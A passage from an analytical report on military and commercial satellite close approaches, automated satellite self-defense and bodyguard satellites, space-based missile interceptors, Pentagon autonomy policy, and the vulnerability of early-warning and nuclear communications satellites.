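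But the probability of collision can be low even when the miss distance is small, if the tracking is accurate enough. If the station and the satellite had a combined radius of 30 m and were due to miss by 1 km, the formula above gives a probability of about 4 in 100 million for a tracking error of 200 m, and about 2 in 10,000, thousands of times higher, for an error of 500 m. If Space Command had SpaceX's planned path and China had only its own tracking data, both could have been right to act as they did.

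The July pass may also have been a real case of both spacecraft maneuvering. McDowell found that Starlink-1095 seemed to make a small avoidance burn around the same time as the station, apparently without any communication between the operators. The spacecraft did not collide, but with astronauts aboard the station, neither operator should have been guessing what the other would do.

After the incidents, Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China's sensibility* (2021) cited Chinese experts who would not rule out that SpaceX was testing how well China could detect and respond to the approaches. A satellite that descends to nearly the station's altitude and stays there for a week would look odd to anyone who didn't know why. But both satellites had ordinary reasons to be there. Starlink-1095 was descending for disposal, and Starlink-2305 was climbing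 after launch. Their orbits were tilted about 53 degrees from the equator and the station's about 41.5 degrees, so they could pass the station only at 1.5 km/s or more, and neither could have stayed beside it without a very large change of orbital plane.

In February 2022, China objected that the United States could not set emergency thresholds unilaterally, according to Space Daily's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022). The complaint was reasonable, given how much thresholds vary even among American operators. China also began publishing its space station's orbital elements every day, which helped others plan around the station.

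### A Chinese satellite near a Starlink

In December 2025, one of nine satellites from a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 m from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km, and this time SpaceX complained. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls, quoted in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. The launch company, CAS Space, pointed out that the pass came two days after launch, later than launch checks usually cover. McDowell writes in Jonathan's Space Report that American tracking data arrived too late for Starlink-6079 to avoid the new satellite.

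The cause was probably a gap in the warning system. Launch checks end before trackers have cataloged the new satellites, and according to SpaceX's filing, the gap can last from a day to several weeks. SpaceX attributed five of the 22 failed avoidances to this gap. Three involved satellites from that Chinese launch, but the other two involved satellites launched on Electron, a rocket built by the American company Rocket Lab. Nicolls complained about poor coordination and did not suggest that anyone had aimed the satellite at Starlink.

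### Telling an avoidance burn from an approach

Most avoidance burns are easy to distinguish from an approach like Kosmos 2612's to ICEYE-X36, which involved a fuel-intensive plane change and a long stay nearby. A satellite avoiding a collision changes its speed slightly and passes the other object at several kilometers per second. It would need about 13,300 burns of 1 cm/s to turn its orbital plane by 1 degree, which would take almost 300 years at the rate a second-generation Starlink satellite makes avoidance burns.

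SpaceX's filing provides good evidence that governments can tolerate frequent avoidance burns near their satellites. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites most often moved to avoid were Chinese. One was Yaogan-36 04C, part of a series that Western analysts consider military reconnaissance satellites. Starlink satellites moved to avoid it 1,057 times in six months, or almost six times a day, and China is not known to have treated any of those burns as a threat.

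An operator could hide a hostile approach among so many avoidance burns if the target were in the same orbital plane. A forward burn of 1 cm/s, if never reversed, makes a satellite drift about 2.6 km a day, or nearly 80 km a month. Burns like this could bring it close to the target while each looked like routine avoidance. To stay there, though, the satellite would have to stop drifting, and an observer who tracked it for several days would probably notice.

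Comparing a satellite's movement with its published path is a better way to judge a maneuver than looking at the burn alone. If a Starlink satellite burns and then follows the path SpaceX has published, the maneuver is probably routine. If it leaves that path without explanation, operators of nearby satellites have reason to ask why. This test does not work for operators that publish nothing, including many whose intentions are in doubt.

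### The hard cases

A small burn can create a collision risk. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite maneuvered without notice, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. A burn along the direction of travel could cause that shift by changing the satellite's speed by only about 0.2 m/s. An attacker trying to ram a satellite where the two orbits cross could make the same burn.

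The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of SpaceX detecting the maneuver. SpaceX suggests that waiting for human approval might have been too slow. Quick tracking helped, but the satellite seems to have had several hours left, so a person on duty could probably have approved the burn in time.

An operator who treated every unannounced maneuver near its satellites as an attack would nearly always be wrong. Over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver, and there is no public evidence that any of them was hostile. Avoidance maneuvers can cause some of these approaches, since a satellite that moves away from one object may move closer to another, whose owner might see only the approach.

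Slow passes within a shared orbital plane are also hard to interpret. In November 2026, two Chinese satellites, Shiyan-32 02 and 03, practiced flying close together in an orbit tilted 53 degrees from the equator. Thousands of Starlink satellites use the same tilt, and the pair's orbital plane is close to that of hundreds of them, according to Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026). Sharing a plane is a useful warning sign elsewhere in LEO, but here it is little help in identifying which satellite, if any, the pair's operator might be interested in. So far the two have approached only each other, but if one drifted past a Starlink satellite, the pass could take hours, and each operator might see the other's corrections as a response to its own.

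Military payloads on commercial satellites would make even routine burns suspicious. SpaceX sells a version of Starlink called Starshield to governments and armed forces. Observers couldn't tell from a satellite's track whether it carried a military sensor, or whether software or an officer had ordered a burn. If China believed that ordinary Starlink satellites carried military sensors, it might see their daily burns around Yaogan-36 04C as cover for inspecting it.

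Even without hidden payloads, Starlink is useful for watching military satellites. The star trackers that help it avoid collisions can also record the movements of a reconnaissance satellite, including burns its owner would prefer to keep secret. SpaceX offers conjunction warnings based on these data to any operator that shares its satellites' planned paths, so China could receive them only by revealing where its satellites are going.

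The confusion could get worse as armed forces build large constellations of their own. Ormsbee writes that the US Space Development Agency, which buys satellites for the Space Force, envisions a constellation that can respond to threats autonomously. A satellite that could avoid both debris and attackers might make the same burn in either case. Because the United States has not said which satellites carry its weapons in orbit, a Chinese commander might suspect that the satellite was responding to an attacker rather than debris, especially during a crisis.

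## How much of a satellite's defense is automated, and how fast must it be?

Operators could automate collision avoidance with little controversy partly because most conjunctions leave hours to correct a mistake. A deliberate attack might also leave hours, or only a few seconds, depending on how far away it starts and how fast it approaches.

| Threat | Starting distance | Closing speed | Time to arrive |
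|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach, typical of an inspector | 1 km | 0.1 m/s | 2.8 hours |
| Sudden lunge by a satellite already nearby | 1 km | 10 m/s | 100 seconds |
| Projectile as fast as the one Kosmos 2543 released | 20 km | 140 to 186 m/s | About 2 minutes |
| Object in a crossing orbit | 1,000 km | 10 km/s | 100 seconds |
| Laser beam or jamming signal | 1,000 km | Speed of light | 0.003 seconds |

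These times are for a straight path, which is accurate enough over a few minutes. Over several hours, orbital motion bends the path and changes the arrival time.

People have plenty of time to respond to the slow approach. Kosmos 2612 took about a day to close in on ICEYE-X36, long enough for controllers to meet and debate what to do. The lunge and the projectile leave only enough time for one person with authority to trigger a response, and only if that person is already watching. Nobody can react to a laser before it hits, because its light is the first sign of the attack.

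A fast decision helps only if the satellite can use the time it saves. Suppose a satellite can accelerate at 0.01 m/s². If its software fires the thrusters at once, the satellite moves 50 m in 100 seconds. If a person takes 60 of those seconds to approve the burn, it moves only 8 m, because the distance grows with the square of the time. Fifty meters might be enough to dodge a piece of debris, but an interceptor that can steer would follow, and some attacks are too fast for even software to respond to.

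Gaps in ground contact can leave an operator no time to respond, even to a slow threat. A satellite 500 km up stays above a ground station's horizon for at most 12 minutes per orbit, and because the Earth turns underneath it, on many orbits it never comes into the station's view. An operator with a single station could be out of contact for hours, and an approach at 0.1 m/s might begin and end in that time. More stations or relay satellites shorten the gaps, and a satellite in GEO can stay in constant view of one station, with a radio round trip of about a quarter of a second. But an attacker can create a gap wherever it suits the attack by jamming the command link.

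### What a satellite could do without waiting for orders

A satellite or its escort could respond to a threat in several ways, which differ in how easily the satellite's owner can reverse them and in what the other side sees.

| Response | Can the owner undo it? | How it may look to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a shutter over a sensor | Yes, though the sensor misses whatever happens meanwhile | Probably like nothing at all |
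| Changing radio frequency | Yes | Like a sign that jamming worked, if anyone was jamming |
| Maneuvering away | The satellite can return, but the propellant is gone | Like an escape, or the start of an approach to something else |
| Moving a bodyguard in between | Yes, at some cost in propellant | Like an unannounced close approach |
| Jamming the intruder | Usually, by switching off the transmitter | Like an attack, especially if the intruder was only inspecting |
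| Firing at the intruder | No | Like an act of war, possibly with debris to prove it |

Closing a shutter is the easiest response to automate because it has to happen at once, can be reversed by reopening the shutter, and threatens nobody. A false alarm can still do harm if the shutter closes while the satellite is watching for something important, such as a missile launch.

Software that closes a satellite's shutter to protect it from lasers must distinguish dangerous light from harmless light. The UK government is funding sensors to detect lasers that adversaries might use to dazzle satellites or intercept communications. Rozouvan reports in *UK's sensors will distinguish between 'benign and hostile lasers' targeting satellites* that the sensors will detect any laser light above a certain threshold, from the ground or from space, including light used only to measure the satellite's orbit.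 A satellite that closed its shutter at every flash would sometimes blind itself unnecessarily.

Keeping a bodyguard satellite between an intruder and the satellite it protects takes relatively little propellant. Close to the protected satellite, the equations of relative motion are almost exactly linear, so any path an intruder can coast along has a half-size copy that a bodyguard can coast along too. If the intruder circles at 1 km, the bodyguard can circle at 500 m and stay on the line between them without firing a thruster. When the intruder burns, the bodyguard has to burn half as much in the same direction, and it drifts farther off the line with every minute of delay. Meanwhile, the intruder's owner sees a foreign satellite 500 m away copying its maneuvers.

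Jamming and firing are different because they act on somebody else's satellite. If the intruder turns out to have been harmless, switching off a jammer ends the interference but doesn't change the fact that it happened, and a shot already fired can't be called off.

### Which defenses exist, and which are plans

Most publicly known hardware for active defense is still on the ground or only planned. Many details come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*, which draws on the Secure World Foundation's 2026 report.

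The U.S. Space Force's Rapid Capabilities Office started a project in 2025 to put threat-warning sensors on satellites. The sensors are meant to alert operators to nearby hazards, leaving the response to people. As of spring 2026, the Space Force had not discussed any bodyguard satellite. In September it admitted that it operates weapons in orbit, which makes it more plausible that it has a bodyguard satellite, but officials have not said so.

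France announced in 2019 that it wanted "patroller" satellites armed with lasers. In 2024 it joined a European Defence Fund project to develop an autonomous bodyguard satellite. The fund's fact sheet describes a spacecraft that could "counteract with a robot or laser". The planned cost of $6.5 million over three years is small for a military satellite, especially an armed one. The word "autonomous" in the project's name doesn't show whether the software could use the robot or laser without human approval.

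Japan plans to launch a prototype bodyguard satellite by 2029. India announced in 2026 that it would fly one before the end of the year. The Secure World Foundation traces that decision to a 2024 incident in which a neighboring country's satellite reportedly came within a kilometer of an Indian one. Germany's space security strategy of November 2025 calls for agile bodyguard satellites that are hard to detect, and for spaceplanes "to inspect and effect an adversary's systems".

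*The RAF launches a new space squadron to defend UK satellites* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the squadron will use electronic warfare among other tools.

Companies are offering more than governments have bought. In October 2026 Astroscale, which develops spacecraft to remove debris, proposed a bodyguard fleet based on the same technology (Pultarova, 2026, *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks*). *European Bodyguard Sats are Closer Thank You Think* (Gorman, 2026) reports that PAVE Space plans a demonstration flight of IBEX, a highly maneuverable spacecraft for commercial and military payloads.

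The most ambitious public plan for autonomy comes from Shield Space, a British startup. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a car-sized carrier that would release up to 100 CubeSats, each about the size of a microwave oven, to intercept threats to Western satellites. The company says the CubeSats would use lasers or microwaves to defend a satellite even if controllers lost contact with them. Its chief executive, Graeme Ritchie, says a 100-satellite mission would cost under £100 million.

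Shield Space has scheduled a much more modest test than the full swarm. In late 2027 it intends to fly Project Broadsword, in which one CubeSat will start 100 km from a smaller target and approach to within 100 m. The company will test four stages of autonomy, starting with a person in the loop and ending with a spacecraft that is "approximately" fully autonomous. Tech.eu's *Shield Space completes £2M raise to strengthen space security efforts* (2026) reports that the company raised £2 million towards its first orbital test, about a fiftieth of the price of the full swarm. NASA's Starling mission showed from 2023 that four small satellites can coordinate themselves with little help from the ground, but they had no opponent. Nobody has publicly solved the separate problem of fitting thrusters, sensors, computers, power and a useful weapon into a microwave-sized satellite.

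Little is publicly known about how Chinese and Russian satellites defend themselves. In the clearest case, China's two Shiyan-12 satellites evaded an American inspector satellite in January 2022, but they were in GEO, where controllers could have ordered the maneuvers by radio.

### Interceptors in orbit

Missile defense leaves much less time to decide than guarding a satellite does. Golden Dome, the American missile defense program, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles at various stages of flight. A good time to hit a long-range missile is while its engines are burning, because the exhaust is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys. The engines burn for roughly three to five minutes.

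By a rough calculation, a one-minute human decision can quadruple the number of interceptors a space-based missile defense needs. Suppose an interceptor averages 5 km/s and has two minutes to reach a missile, so it can cover 600 km. Keeping one interceptor within reach of every point on Earth takes about 4(a/d)² interceptors, where a is the radius of the orbit and d is the reach. For an orbit 500 km up, that is about 525. If a person spends one of the two minutes deciding, the reach falls to 300 km and the number rises to about 2,100. The real figures depend on the orbits chosen, the speed of the interceptors and how many missiles arrive at once, but the number needed still varies with the inverse square of the reach. A designer who wants a smaller fleet therefore has a strong reason to shorten the human decision or remove it.

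The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the planned American fleet at hundreds or potentially thousands of interceptors. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the system and hopes for a first test in 2028. The Pentagon expects all of Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

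Testing so far has been on the ground. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, reports that the two companies finished ground tests in August. Golden Dome's first large tests focused on command software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Faster links leave more of those few minutes for a person or machine to make a decision.

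China may have tried such an interception already. Three unnamed people told Reuters that in late October 2026 the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. They didn't say whether the projectile hit the missile. Chinese state media had said the satellite was for experiments "related to space environment exploration", and China's defense ministry did not respond to Reuters.

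There is little outside evidence of the reported test. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that LeoLabs saw minor signs of possibly anomalous behavior on September 2 and October 27, but not enough to establish a link to the test. Shiyan-33's path also lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan on October 31, according to *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026), but nobody has confirmed a connection. The Pentagon said it was aware of the incident. Some kind of weapons test probably took place, but the details come from anonymous sources.

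If the account is right, the projectile almost certainly steered itself, since no human controller could correct its course at a closing speed of several kilometers per second. But software may not have made the decision to fire. The testers, unlike a defender in a war, knew in advance when and where the missile would launch, so they could have scheduled the shot days ahead.

The same interceptor could threaten satellites, since a coasting satellite's predictable path makes it an easier target than a climbing missile. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials see the Chinese system as a danger to their satellites for this reason, and Chinese officials could say the same of Golden Dome.

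### Pursuit and evasion as a game

To study how well a satellite could escape a pursuer or defend another satellite, engineers model the encounter as a game in which the two sides have conflicting goals and choose their engine burns at the same time. Most studies test one method in one situation, but *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) examines when a more sophisticated method makes any difference.

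The study compared two families of methods. Feedback rules compute a burn from the opponent's current position. Planners simulate many sequences of burns against a guess about the opponent's behavior. They then combine the sequences, giving the best ones more weight, make the first burn of the result, and start again ten seconds later. The study tested each method in 90 combinations of relative thrust and relative propellant, with 128 simulated encounters per combination.

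In the pursuit game, a pursuer with 5 m/s of delta-v starts 300 m from its target and has 30 minutes to come within 10 m. Against five of the six kinds of evader, using the best planner instead of the best feedback rule changed the chance of capture by 10 percentage points or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. Against an evader that simply fled at full thrust, the side with more propellant usually won, and planning mattered mainly where the two sides were closely matched. In one such case, where the evader had slightly more thrust but only three quarters as much delta-v, the best planner caught it 77 percent of the time and the best feedback rule 13 percent.

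The other game is closer to a bodyguard's job. An attacker starts 1 km from a protected satellite and tries to get within 50 m of it. A guard starts 200 m from the satellite and wins if it first gets within 10 m of the attacker, or if it keeps the attacker outside 50 m for 30 minutes. The results below are for an attacker that plans ahead and has the same thrust and propellant as the guard.

| Guard | Successful defenses |
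|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% |
| Best feedback rule | 1% |
| Best planner | 83% |

Against each of the four most dangerous kinds of attacker, the best planner beat the best feedback rule by at least 10 points in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations. The feedback rules still fell short when given extra propellant. Against one attacker that itself used a feedback rule, two of the guards kept passing 35 to 40 m away because they reacted to its current position while it was still accelerating. The planner that forecast the attacker's path to the satellite came within 9 m and used less propellant.

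The guard that does nothing reasonably approximates a bodyguard satellite waiting for orders. Each of these encounters ended within 20 minutes, when the attacker got through, was caught or ran out of propellant. In low Earth orbit, a guard that depended on a single ground station could easily be out of contact for all 20 minutes.

A satellite's computer is probably fast enough to run the planner. On one high-end graphics processor, the planner made about two million decisions in 28 seconds. If the work scales down evenly, a computer 100,000 times slower could still make several decisions in the ten seconds between burns.

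Sensor error is a bigger problem, because planning far ahead helps only if the planner starts from an accurate estimate. In a closely matched pursuit, the best planner's success rate fell from 84 to 5 percent when it relied on a noisy sensor, even though its estimate of the target's position was off by only 3.5 m on average. A simpler method stayed near 30 percent.

Sportelli and colleagues built a controller for an attacking spacecraft in the game Kerbal Space Program. The spacecraft had to get within 5 m of a target that periodically dodged, without letting a guard come within 10 m. The team did not know how the guard's software worked. The controller succeeded in 940 of 1,000 runs, ran out of time in 44 and was caught by the guard in 16. It won the 2026 competition for which they built it.

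In a smaller comparison, with 25 runs each, the adaptive controller succeeded 72 percent of the time, a version with fixed settings 60 percent and a basic version 28 percent. The adaptive version beat the fixed one by only three runs, which could easily be luck. But its success rate was too far below the 94 percent it achieved in the larger set of runs for luck to explain, so the two sets probably weren't equally hard.

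When the optimizer that chooses the controller's thrust cannot find a path that satisfies all its limits, the software cuts the weight it gives to avoiding the guard to half, then to 30 percent, and as a last resort to zero. This is sensible in a competition, where being caught means losing one run. In a real encounter, an inspector built this way would keep its distance only while it could find a path within its limits.

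Both simulations leave out many engineering details. Eddy and his coauthors used simplified orbital motion, instant engine burns and one spacecraft per side, and did not model batteries or the Earth's shadow. They also counted a capture whenever the pursuer passed near the evader, at any speed. When they required the pursuer to match the evader's speed to within 0.5 m/s, which it would need to do to grab the evader, no pursuer caught more than 9 percent of fleeing evaders.

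The game's larger omission is uncertainty about whether the other spacecraft is hostile. Both players know from the start that they are opponents, and neither is penalized for attacking a repair craft by mistake. Eddy and colleagues hope that studying such encounters openly will make conflict less likely, because bargaining theory predicts that fully informed rivals will settle when fighting would harm them both. But in their results the winner depends on propellant, thrust and sensor quality, which military operators keep secret, so real rivals may not know enough to settle.

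### Arguments for and against automatic defense

Speed is a good reason to automate closing shutters, changing frequencies and intercepting missiles, but a weaker reason to automate responses to close approaches. An intruding spacecraft usually needs days to get into position, and the target's owner can use that time to decide what to do if it comes closer. A response within seconds is needed only at the end of the approach, and often only because nobody decided earlier how to respond.

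The risk of losing the command link is a stronger argument for automation. A satellite that can act only on command is helpless once an attacker jams that link, which gives the attacker a reason to jam it first. Jamming gains the attacker less if the satellite can at least move away by itself. Automation also helps with large numbers, because no staff could follow 100 CubeSats through a fight, or thousands of interceptors through a missile attack, and make a considered decision for each.

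If attacks are rare, most alarms about hostile approaches could be false, and an automated defense would respond to each one. An unnecessary frequency change is a nuisance, but jamming a foreign satellite by mistake could start the confrontation it was meant to prevent.

Opponents can also exploit a predictable reaction. Suppose a satellite moves aside with a 1 m/s burn whenever an intruder passes, then returns with another. With 100 m/s of delta-v, it could do this 50 times. An intruder at the height from which Kosmos 2612 first passed ICEYE-X36 would come by every six and a half days without using any propellant. If the satellite reacted at that distance, it would run out of propellant in less than a year. An opponent could also come a little closer each time until the satellite moved, to learn what distance triggers a reaction, then stay just outside it.

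The pursuit games contain a version of this problem. An evader that planned for a pursuer heading straight at it escaped pursuers that followed some feedback rules, but pursuers that planned their moves usually caught it if it had less thrust than they did. An evader that planned for one particular feedback rule escaped the planning pursuers if it had at least three quarters of their thrust, but with half its pursuer's thrust it lost to one that followed a different feedback rule. An attacker who knew which kind of pursuer the software expected could use a different kind. Randomizing the satellite's response would make it harder to exploit, but also harder for the operator of a harmless satellite nearby to predict.

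Two automatic defenses could also set each other off. If an inspector drifts towards a satellite, the satellite's bodyguard might move in between, and the inspector's own escort might classify that as an attack and close in. Each side's software would be following its rules, and the exchange could be over before either side's satellites next passed over a ground station. Nobody has publicly reported such an incident, and both sides would need armed or at least assertive escorts. Few countries are known to have these, but the bodyguard programs would make such an incident more likely.

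On balance, automating the responses that affect only the satellite itself seems justified, with limits on how much propellant it may use. The case for automatic jamming or firing in defense of a satellite is much weaker, because when there is time to stop an attack, there is usually also time to consult a person. A projectile released from nearby is an exception, but warning the intruder off while it is still far away would do more to address that threat than firing faster.

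### What US policy requires

American policy doesn't forbid weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them.

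Little of this applies to the mildest responses. A satellite that closes a shutter, changes frequency or moves away is not using a weapon, even if it acts autonomously. Jamming does count as using a weapon, but the directive exempts autonomous systems from the senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and jamming a satellite would normally qualify. Jamming may therefore get less scrutiny than an autonomous gun, although it is the response most likely to be both automated and misread. The exemption makes more sense on a battlefield, where a jammed radio recovers in minutes, than in orbit, where the jammed satellite could belong to a nuclear power that is not at war.

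The rules are less clear for a bodyguard satellite that fires. The 2023 version of the directive also exempts systems that defend uncrewed "vehicles" and "vessels" against equipment, provided an operator supervises them. Pentagon lawyers would have to decide whether a satellite counts as a vehicle, and an operator can do little to supervise one that is out of contact. The 2012 version addressed lost contact for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its link failed, it was not to select new targets. Shield Space proposes a CubeSat that would keep using its laser after losing contact with its controllers. It would not count as semi-autonomous unless an operator had already selected the target. Shield Space is British, so the directive would apply only if the American armed forces bought its satellites.

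While the Pentagon is pushing AI into more weapons, people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will probably be harder to apply to Golden Dome than to any bodyguard satellite. Because the system would have two minutes to reach a missile, a commander might have to authorize it in advance, by approving the rules and switching it on when a crisis begins. The commander would still be exercising human judgment, but before knowing which launch the software would respond to or whether that launch was an attack.

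## Why are early-warning and nuclear communications satellites so sensitive?

Early-warning satellites detect missiles by their heat. In the United States and Russia, they provide the first notice of a launch to commanders who have minutes to respond. Other satellites would carry a president's order to the nuclear forces. Both belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and centers through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The most important of these satellites are few, and most are in GEO, where foreign inspector satellites already operate. Nearly all of them also support conventional forces.

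### How satellites and radars detect an attack

Infrared sensors can pick out a rising missile's hot exhaust plume against the cooler Earth. Egeli (2021), in *Space-to-Space Warfare and Proximity Operations*, writes that satellites typically give the first warning less than a minute after liftoff. A satellite in GEO has about 42 percent of the Earth's surface in view, so a few of them can watch nearly all of it except the polar regions. The plume disappears when the engines burn out a few minutes after liftoff, and radar then has to track the warheads as they coast through space.

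Radar can confirm that a missile is coming and show where it will land, but it detects the missile much later than satellites do because it cannot see over the horizon. A radar can detect a warhead 1,200 km up, near the top of an intercontinental flight, only within about 3,600 km, measured along the ground. According to Egeli, radars detect such a missile roughly halfway through its flight, about 15 minutes after satellites do. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, satellites give more than 29 minutes of warning and radar alone gives about 15. Leaders have less time than that to decide, because officers must first assess the warning, and an order then has to reach the forces.

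The extra minutes matter most to a country that may launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive, a policy called launch on warning. *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), by Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes this policy to both the United States and Russia. The American military prefers the term "launch under attack", which implies more confidence that the attack is real. A country that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards needs early warning less.

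### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the only Soviet early-warning satellite on watch reported a salvo of American missiles after its sensor picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds above the United States. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, wanted corroboration before treating the report as real. According to Egeli, he waited until the missiles should have come within range of ground-based radar, which detected nothing.

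A second satellite might have exposed the error, since sunlight reflected off the clouds would have reached it at a different angle. But two satellites with the same kind of sensor can share a weakness. Radar sends out its own signal and measures the echo, so a bright cloud does not cause the same error. Military planners call the use of two different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

A made-up example shows how much the second sensor helps. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce one false alarm a year, at random and independently, and commanders believe a satellite alarm only if a radar alarm follows within 15 minutes. A year contains about 35,000 quarter-hours, so the two false alarms would coincide about once in 35,000 years. If an enemy disabled the satellites, commanders would face one false alarm a year from the radars, with no second sensor to check it against and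 half as much warning time.

The protection depends on the errors being independent. *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* (Ayala Arboleda, 2026) mentions a report that a company is developing AI tools to combine data from current and future American early-warning satellites. Such tools could catch an error that affects a single satellite, but a fault in the shared software could distort the data from all of them.

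Waiting for radar confirmation also uses up most of the time the satellites gain. Leaders can spend the wait gathering advisers and looking for other explanations, but they will have only about 15 minutes left when confirmation comes.

### The warning systems of the three countries

The United States launched its first Defense Support Program (DSP) satellite in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that both took part in the Apollo Maneuvers exercise early that month before moving to a graveyard orbit above GEO. Chinese commentators took the exercise for attack practice, but it included these two satellites built to warn of nuclear attack. Knowing what type of satellite made an unusual move may therefore reveal little about why it moved.

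The main American system is now the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Sodders, in *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*, describes it as six satellites in GEO and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. These orbits keep a satellite over the far north for hours at a time, which makes up for the poor view of the Arctic from GEO.

The Pentagon plans to add satellites in several other orbits. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the planned numbers:

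| System | Orbit | Number | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS | GEO and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on other satellites | In service; the last GEO satellite became operational in 2023 |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | GEO and highly elliptical | 4 | First GEO satellite complete and available for launch since January 2026 |
| Medium-orbit missile warning | Between LEO and GEO | 24 to 36 | As of July 2025, first launch expected in spring 2027 |
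| Space Development Agency constellation | LEO | 616, including data relays | Launches under way |

The new satellites are partly a response to hypersonic missiles, which can change course in the atmosphere and are harder to track from GEO. They are also meant to be harder to disable. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then led American nuclear forces, said he would not support buying more "big satellites that make juicy targets".

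Progress has been slow. Albon (2025), in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported a delay to the next-generation satellites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first medium-orbit launch had slipped from late 2026. In LEO, the agency was still trying to launch its fourth batch of operational satellites in October 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026). Those satellites relay data but do not detect missiles. GAO warned that the agency was overestimating how ready some of its technology was, and that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of the lifetime cost of missile warning from LEO. The United States still depends mainly on the six SBIRS satellites in GEO.

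Russia relies more on radar. Its early-warning satellite system decayed after the Cold War, and by 2002 its radars had also deteriorated so much that analysts doubted whether the whole system could support launch on warning. Russia has since built radars that cover every direction from which missiles might come, which the Soviet Union never managed. In 2021, Egeli counted four new early-warning satellites in highly elliptical orbits, the minimum for watching North America and the Atlantic around the clock. Russia planned to add up to ten more, partly because losing any one of the four would open a gap in coverage. In 2023, SIPRI still considered the Russian satellites less mature than SBIRS.

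China's system is newer and more secret. In 2022 the Pentagon estimated that China had at least three early-warning satellites. China registers its TJS satellites as communications satellites, but analysts suspect that some of them provide early warning, and they could do both. American GSSAP satellites have approached several TJS satellites, so they may already have flown close to part of China's nuclear warning system.

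The Pentagon thinks China may be moving towards launch on warning. China denies any change in its policy of nuclear restraint, and it could want early-warning satellites for missile defense or to know that an attack had begun. But if the Pentagon is right, China will become much more sensitive to the loss of a warning satellite than it was when it kept its nuclear forces at low readiness.

### Satellites that carry nuclear orders

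Early warning is of little use if leaders cannot reach their forces. The United States publicly identifies two satellite systems that would carry a president's order to use nuclear weapons, Milstar and its successor, Advanced Extremely High Frequency, both in GEO. In 2020 the United States had 49 dedicated military communications satellites, but only 11 belonged to these two systems, so the total makes American nuclear communications look more robust than they are.

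Losing one satellite would not leave nuclear forces without orders, because leaders have other ways to send them, including cables, relay aircraft and very low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. However, Egeli points out that much of the American and Russian backup equipment dates from the Cold War and some of it has gone out of service. China never built as much backup equipment and has fewer military communications satellites.

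| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites | 6 in GEO, plus sensors in highly elliptical orbits (2026) | 4 in highly elliptical orbits (2021) | At least 3 (2022) |
| Large warning radars | 6, facing mainly north (2020) | 16, covering all approaches (2020) | Some; number unclear |
| Nuclear communications | Specialized GEO satellites, with aging backups | Satellites reportedly play a part, with aging backups | More reliant on satellites, with fewer backups |
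| Launch on warning | Yes | Yes | The Pentagon suspects a shift; China denies it |

The United States has the most to lose from attacks on early-warning satellites. Its radars can detect missiles coming over the Arctic, but for missiles from the south it would depend almost entirely on satellites. Russia could manage better without satellites, though it has fewer to spare. China probably depends on satellites more for communications than for warning. These differences could cause misjudgments, because a Russian planner used to good radar coverage might underestimate how much the loss of one satellite would alarm Washington.

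### Entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of systems, such as satellites, between nuclear and conventional missions. The United States designed DSP to detect Soviet nuclear missiles, but in the 1991 Gulf War it also used the satellites to detect Iraq's shorter-range conventional ones. SBIRS still does both jobs. Early-warning satellites are hard to reserve for nuclear war because ignoring a conventional missile that a sensor has already detected would be wasteful.

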